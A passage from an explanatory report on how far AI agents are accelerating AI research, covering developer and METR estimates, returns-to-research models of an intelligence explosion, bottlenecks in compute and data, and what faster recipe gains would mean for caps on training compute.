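| Unlimited | 94.7% | 1.06× |

Halving the training time would therefore take about 69 successive savings of 1%, spread over many parts of the code. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. If attention took up a fifth of a training run, the full speedup would shorten the run by about 5%.

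Even a 1% saving is worth $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million. Google DeepMind reported that the agent also cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers now use it regularly to design Google's TPU chips, and the next generation includes one of the system's circuit designs. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. The largest gains it listed were at other companies. Klarna, a payments firm, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces about four times as fast to train and run. Their programs probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's training code, which specialists had already optimized.

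### What AI companies report about their own research

A kernel has an automatic test and a clear score, but much of AI research doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

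| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better models and better choices of task could both explain the increase. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These agents were much better at looking after experiments than at the kind of engineering that makes large systems faster.

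OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. This figure measures activity and is weak evidence of its value. Some researchers complained about the agents' judgment. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

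OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the previous report in the series, from September, found that over six months people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

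Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, included staff estimates that the model made them about four times as productive. METR urges caution with such self-reports. In the same system card, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. The Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 system cards also use research tasks with a pass mark based on how long people need to reach a given score. A pass shows that a model can match that much human work on a particular task, but not how much faster the company's own training becomes.

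A fourfold increase in productivity also does not mean fourfold progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase about ten times as large as the one it had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and says that another forecasting model, the AI Futures Project's, implies around eight times. The last column below assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed.

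| Estimate | Labour speedup needed for 2× progress | Progress from a 4× labour speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40× | 1.3× |
| AI Futures Project | about 8× | 1.6× |
| Redwood Research | about 5× | 1.8× |

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 looking for more direct evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public findings. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

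METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found that AI mainly helped by assisting researchers and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them. Anthropic publicly estimated in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two.

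### How faster research could feed on itself

To study whether the pace of AI progress could keep rising, rather than double only once, forecasters use a model with a feedback loop. In this model, research effort makes AI software more efficient, which lets the same chips do more AI research.

The main parameter is the returns to research, *r*. As Epoch AI defines it, doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

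1. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying the total effort so far by 2^(1/r).
2. Once efficiency has doubled, the chips do twice as much research each month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, that ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
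| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. They also depend on how fast software is assumed to have improved, because for a given growth in research effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. Epoch AI says existing estimates assume that efficiency grows 3× a year and should rise several-fold if the true figure is 10×, but by the definition above they would rise only about 2.1-fold.

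The same calculation gives a much lower r for training recipes alone. In Patel and Han's experiment, public recipes improved by 1.24× a year. If r is 1 when all software improves by 3× a year, r for recipes is only about 0.2. Each doubling would then take 16 times as long as the last. This assumes that effort on recipes grew as fast as research effort in general, which nobody has measured.

METR's data from the GPT-2 speed contest suggest the opposite. In this model r equals 1/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, so METR's β of about zero means an r far above 1. But that estimate covers a narrow range of human work, and agents in the same contest ran out of improvements much sooner than people did.

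### What tuning ten times as fast would bring

Suppose agents made recipe improvements arrive ten times as fast. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought guesses that once AI alone can do as much research as people alone, the two together might make progress about ten times as fast as people did.

At 1.24× a year, recipe gains over ten years come to 1.24¹⁰, or about 8.6×. If they hit no limits, developers would get that gain in one year and repeat the 3.7× gain of 2019 to 2025 in just over seven months. Patel and Han's error bars of 1.19× to 1.29× a year put the ten-year gain between 5.7× and 12.8×. If recipe progress sped up by only 1.9×, METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall progress, the yearly gain would rise from 1.24× to about 1.5×.

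Even 8.6× a year is modest compared with some forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. At 8.6× a year, the same improvement would take more than five years.

### Where the gains could run out

Engineering gains on existing chips have the clearest limit. A large developer at about 40% utilization can gain roughly another 2×, which it would use up in four months if efficiency improved at 8.6× a year. Shorter number formats and chips designed with AlphaEvolve can raise the limit, but mostly by replacing hardware, and searching through code faster can't speed up that replacement much. The limit doesn't apply to recipe changes that reduce the number of FLOPs, so it restricts only part of what agents might do.

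Tuning a fixed training recipe soon yields little further improvement. Agents can also change the recipe itself, but they tend to find similar kinds of change. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that the successful changes in Karpathy's experiment included adjustments to AdamW's constants and even new random seeds, whose gains don't carry over to the next model.

The gain in this example is much smaller if the agents run out of tweaks to find. If all the tweaks they can find are worth 2× in total, they will find them in about four months. Recipes then go back to improving at 1.24× a year, and the gain for the whole year is about 2.3× instead of 8.6×.

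Experiments also take compute. If the share of ideas that work stays the same, finding improvements ten times as fast takes ten times as many experiments. With the same chips, agents would have to test each idea with a tenth of the compute or choose ideas that work ten times as often. In METR's trials, experiments made up most of the agents' costs, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents take over other work.

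AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a related argument using Amdahl's law, which also explains why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel had a limited benefit. If agents speed up half of the research process a hundredfold and the other half stays the same, the whole process becomes 1.98 times as fast. If they speed up 80% of it, the process becomes 4.8 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, agents would have to take over work that accounts for more than 90% of the time research now requires, including time spent waiting for experiments.

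This limit may affect small tweaks less than other research, because testing a tweak on a small model takes only minutes. One contributor to the speed contest told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." With a more efficient recipe, some experiments also need less compute. But commercial developers need to know whether a change works in a much larger model.

Testing a tweak at full scale can cost far more than the tweak saves. If a tweak cuts the cost of a full training run by 2%, an extra full-size run to test it would cost 50 times what the tweak saves on one run. Developers therefore have to rely on smaller tests, which can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

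If the largest gains appear only as training runs grow, a fixed stock of chips would slow progress even with unlimited research labour. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs. In its article on data, Forethought says that halving the rate of progress in this way would also halve the estimate of r. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Forethought considers this a plausible way for a software intelligence explosion to fail.

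The argument applies less to ordinary tweaks, because most of their gains seem to be scale-invariant. But those gains have been small, so a large acceleration would require many more tweaks than people have found so far.

### Whether small experiments can predict large gains

Better predictions of large training runs from small ones would ease both the shortage of compute and the difficulty of testing at scale. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicted the result of a full run, a developer could do a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full run. Engineers already extrapolate settings and losses from small models, and agents could automatically train the whole series of models of different sizes. Agents' high success rate at monitoring training runs suggests that they could do this routine work.

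Some large gains also show up in small experiments. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute even at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so researchers who compared the two carefully at several small sizes could have seen both the gain and its growth with scale. METR notes that some improvements to post-training and inference also take little compute to test, and that developers use small trials to reduce the risk of changes to pretraining.

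Extrapolating from small models doesn't work for methods that give no benefit below a certain size. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. If a small model never succeeds, there is no curve to extrapolate. Epoch AI makes the same point about human feedback and reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2 but matter a great deal for large ones.

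Forethought adds that larger runs make it easier to distinguish an improvement that grows with scale from a well-tuned baseline. A method that gives a 3× improvement today might give 100× with more compute. With a fixed compute budget, agents would have to recognise such methods while their advantage was still small, which requires better judgment about which ideas to pursue.

### Better data and new ideas

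Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that agents can improve data as well as recipes, and test the results by experiment. Developers can train small models on different mixtures of text and compare their scores, much as they do with hyperparameters. Improving data could matter more than tuning. In Patel and Han's experiment, data improved efficiency by 1.51× a year, which multiplies to about 62× over ten years, compared with 8.6× for recipes. Epoch AI suggests that better reinforcement-learning environments might even be enough for an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't know how far this could go.

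Gains from better data may also depend on scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering out poor text helped when compute was limited but did harm when compute was plentiful. An agent that tested filters only on small models would then remove too much text for large ones.

Past improvements in data also drew on existing human knowledge. Developers filtered human writing, paid experts for demonstrations and built exercises from existing software. Once models surpass the experts, AI systems will have to create better examples themselves, for instance by spending longer on each problem. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because even if every step took 50% longer, each could still be shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

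New ideas could remove the limits on tuning, because a new architecture changes what there is to tune. The evidence that agents can supply such ideas is mixed so far. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen's early answer is no, based on a test called InnovationEval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. OpenAI's researchers credited some pretraining insights partly to Codex, which suggests that agents already contribute ideas as well as settings, at least when they work with people.

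AI systems have produced original results in mathematics, but those are often easier to check than new training methods. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can verify. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day after finding a sign error. A new training method has no similar proof, so even a good idea has to be tested in experiments, perhaps large ones.

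Anson Ho weighs these arguments and concludes that an intelligence explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He is doubtful about new methods because people would probably have found very large gains already if they were easy to find. The opposing view is that millions of capable AI researchers could search much more widely than people have. Forethought argues that larger training runs might also reveal methods that nobody can detect today.

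### What faster tuning would do to limits on compute

The speed of recipe improvement affects how long a legal cap on training runs would hold back AI capabilities. One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOPs. After three years of better methods, a run at the cap would be equivalent to the following amounts of compute with today's methods:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent compute after three years |
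|---|---|
| 1.24× (Patel and Han's rate for recipes) | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| 3× (the rate the proposal assumes) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| 8.6× (recipe gains ten times as fast) | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |

At the slowest rate, the cap would keep working for years without restrictions on research. At the fastest rate, developers would gain more in three years than they would from a hundred times as much compute, so a government that wanted to hold capabilities down would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research too.

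Scale-dependent methods create the opposite problem for a plan called *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10³² by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, and anyone who tried it would have noticed. Agents that can try thousands of variations with little effort would make such a discovery even harder to prevent.
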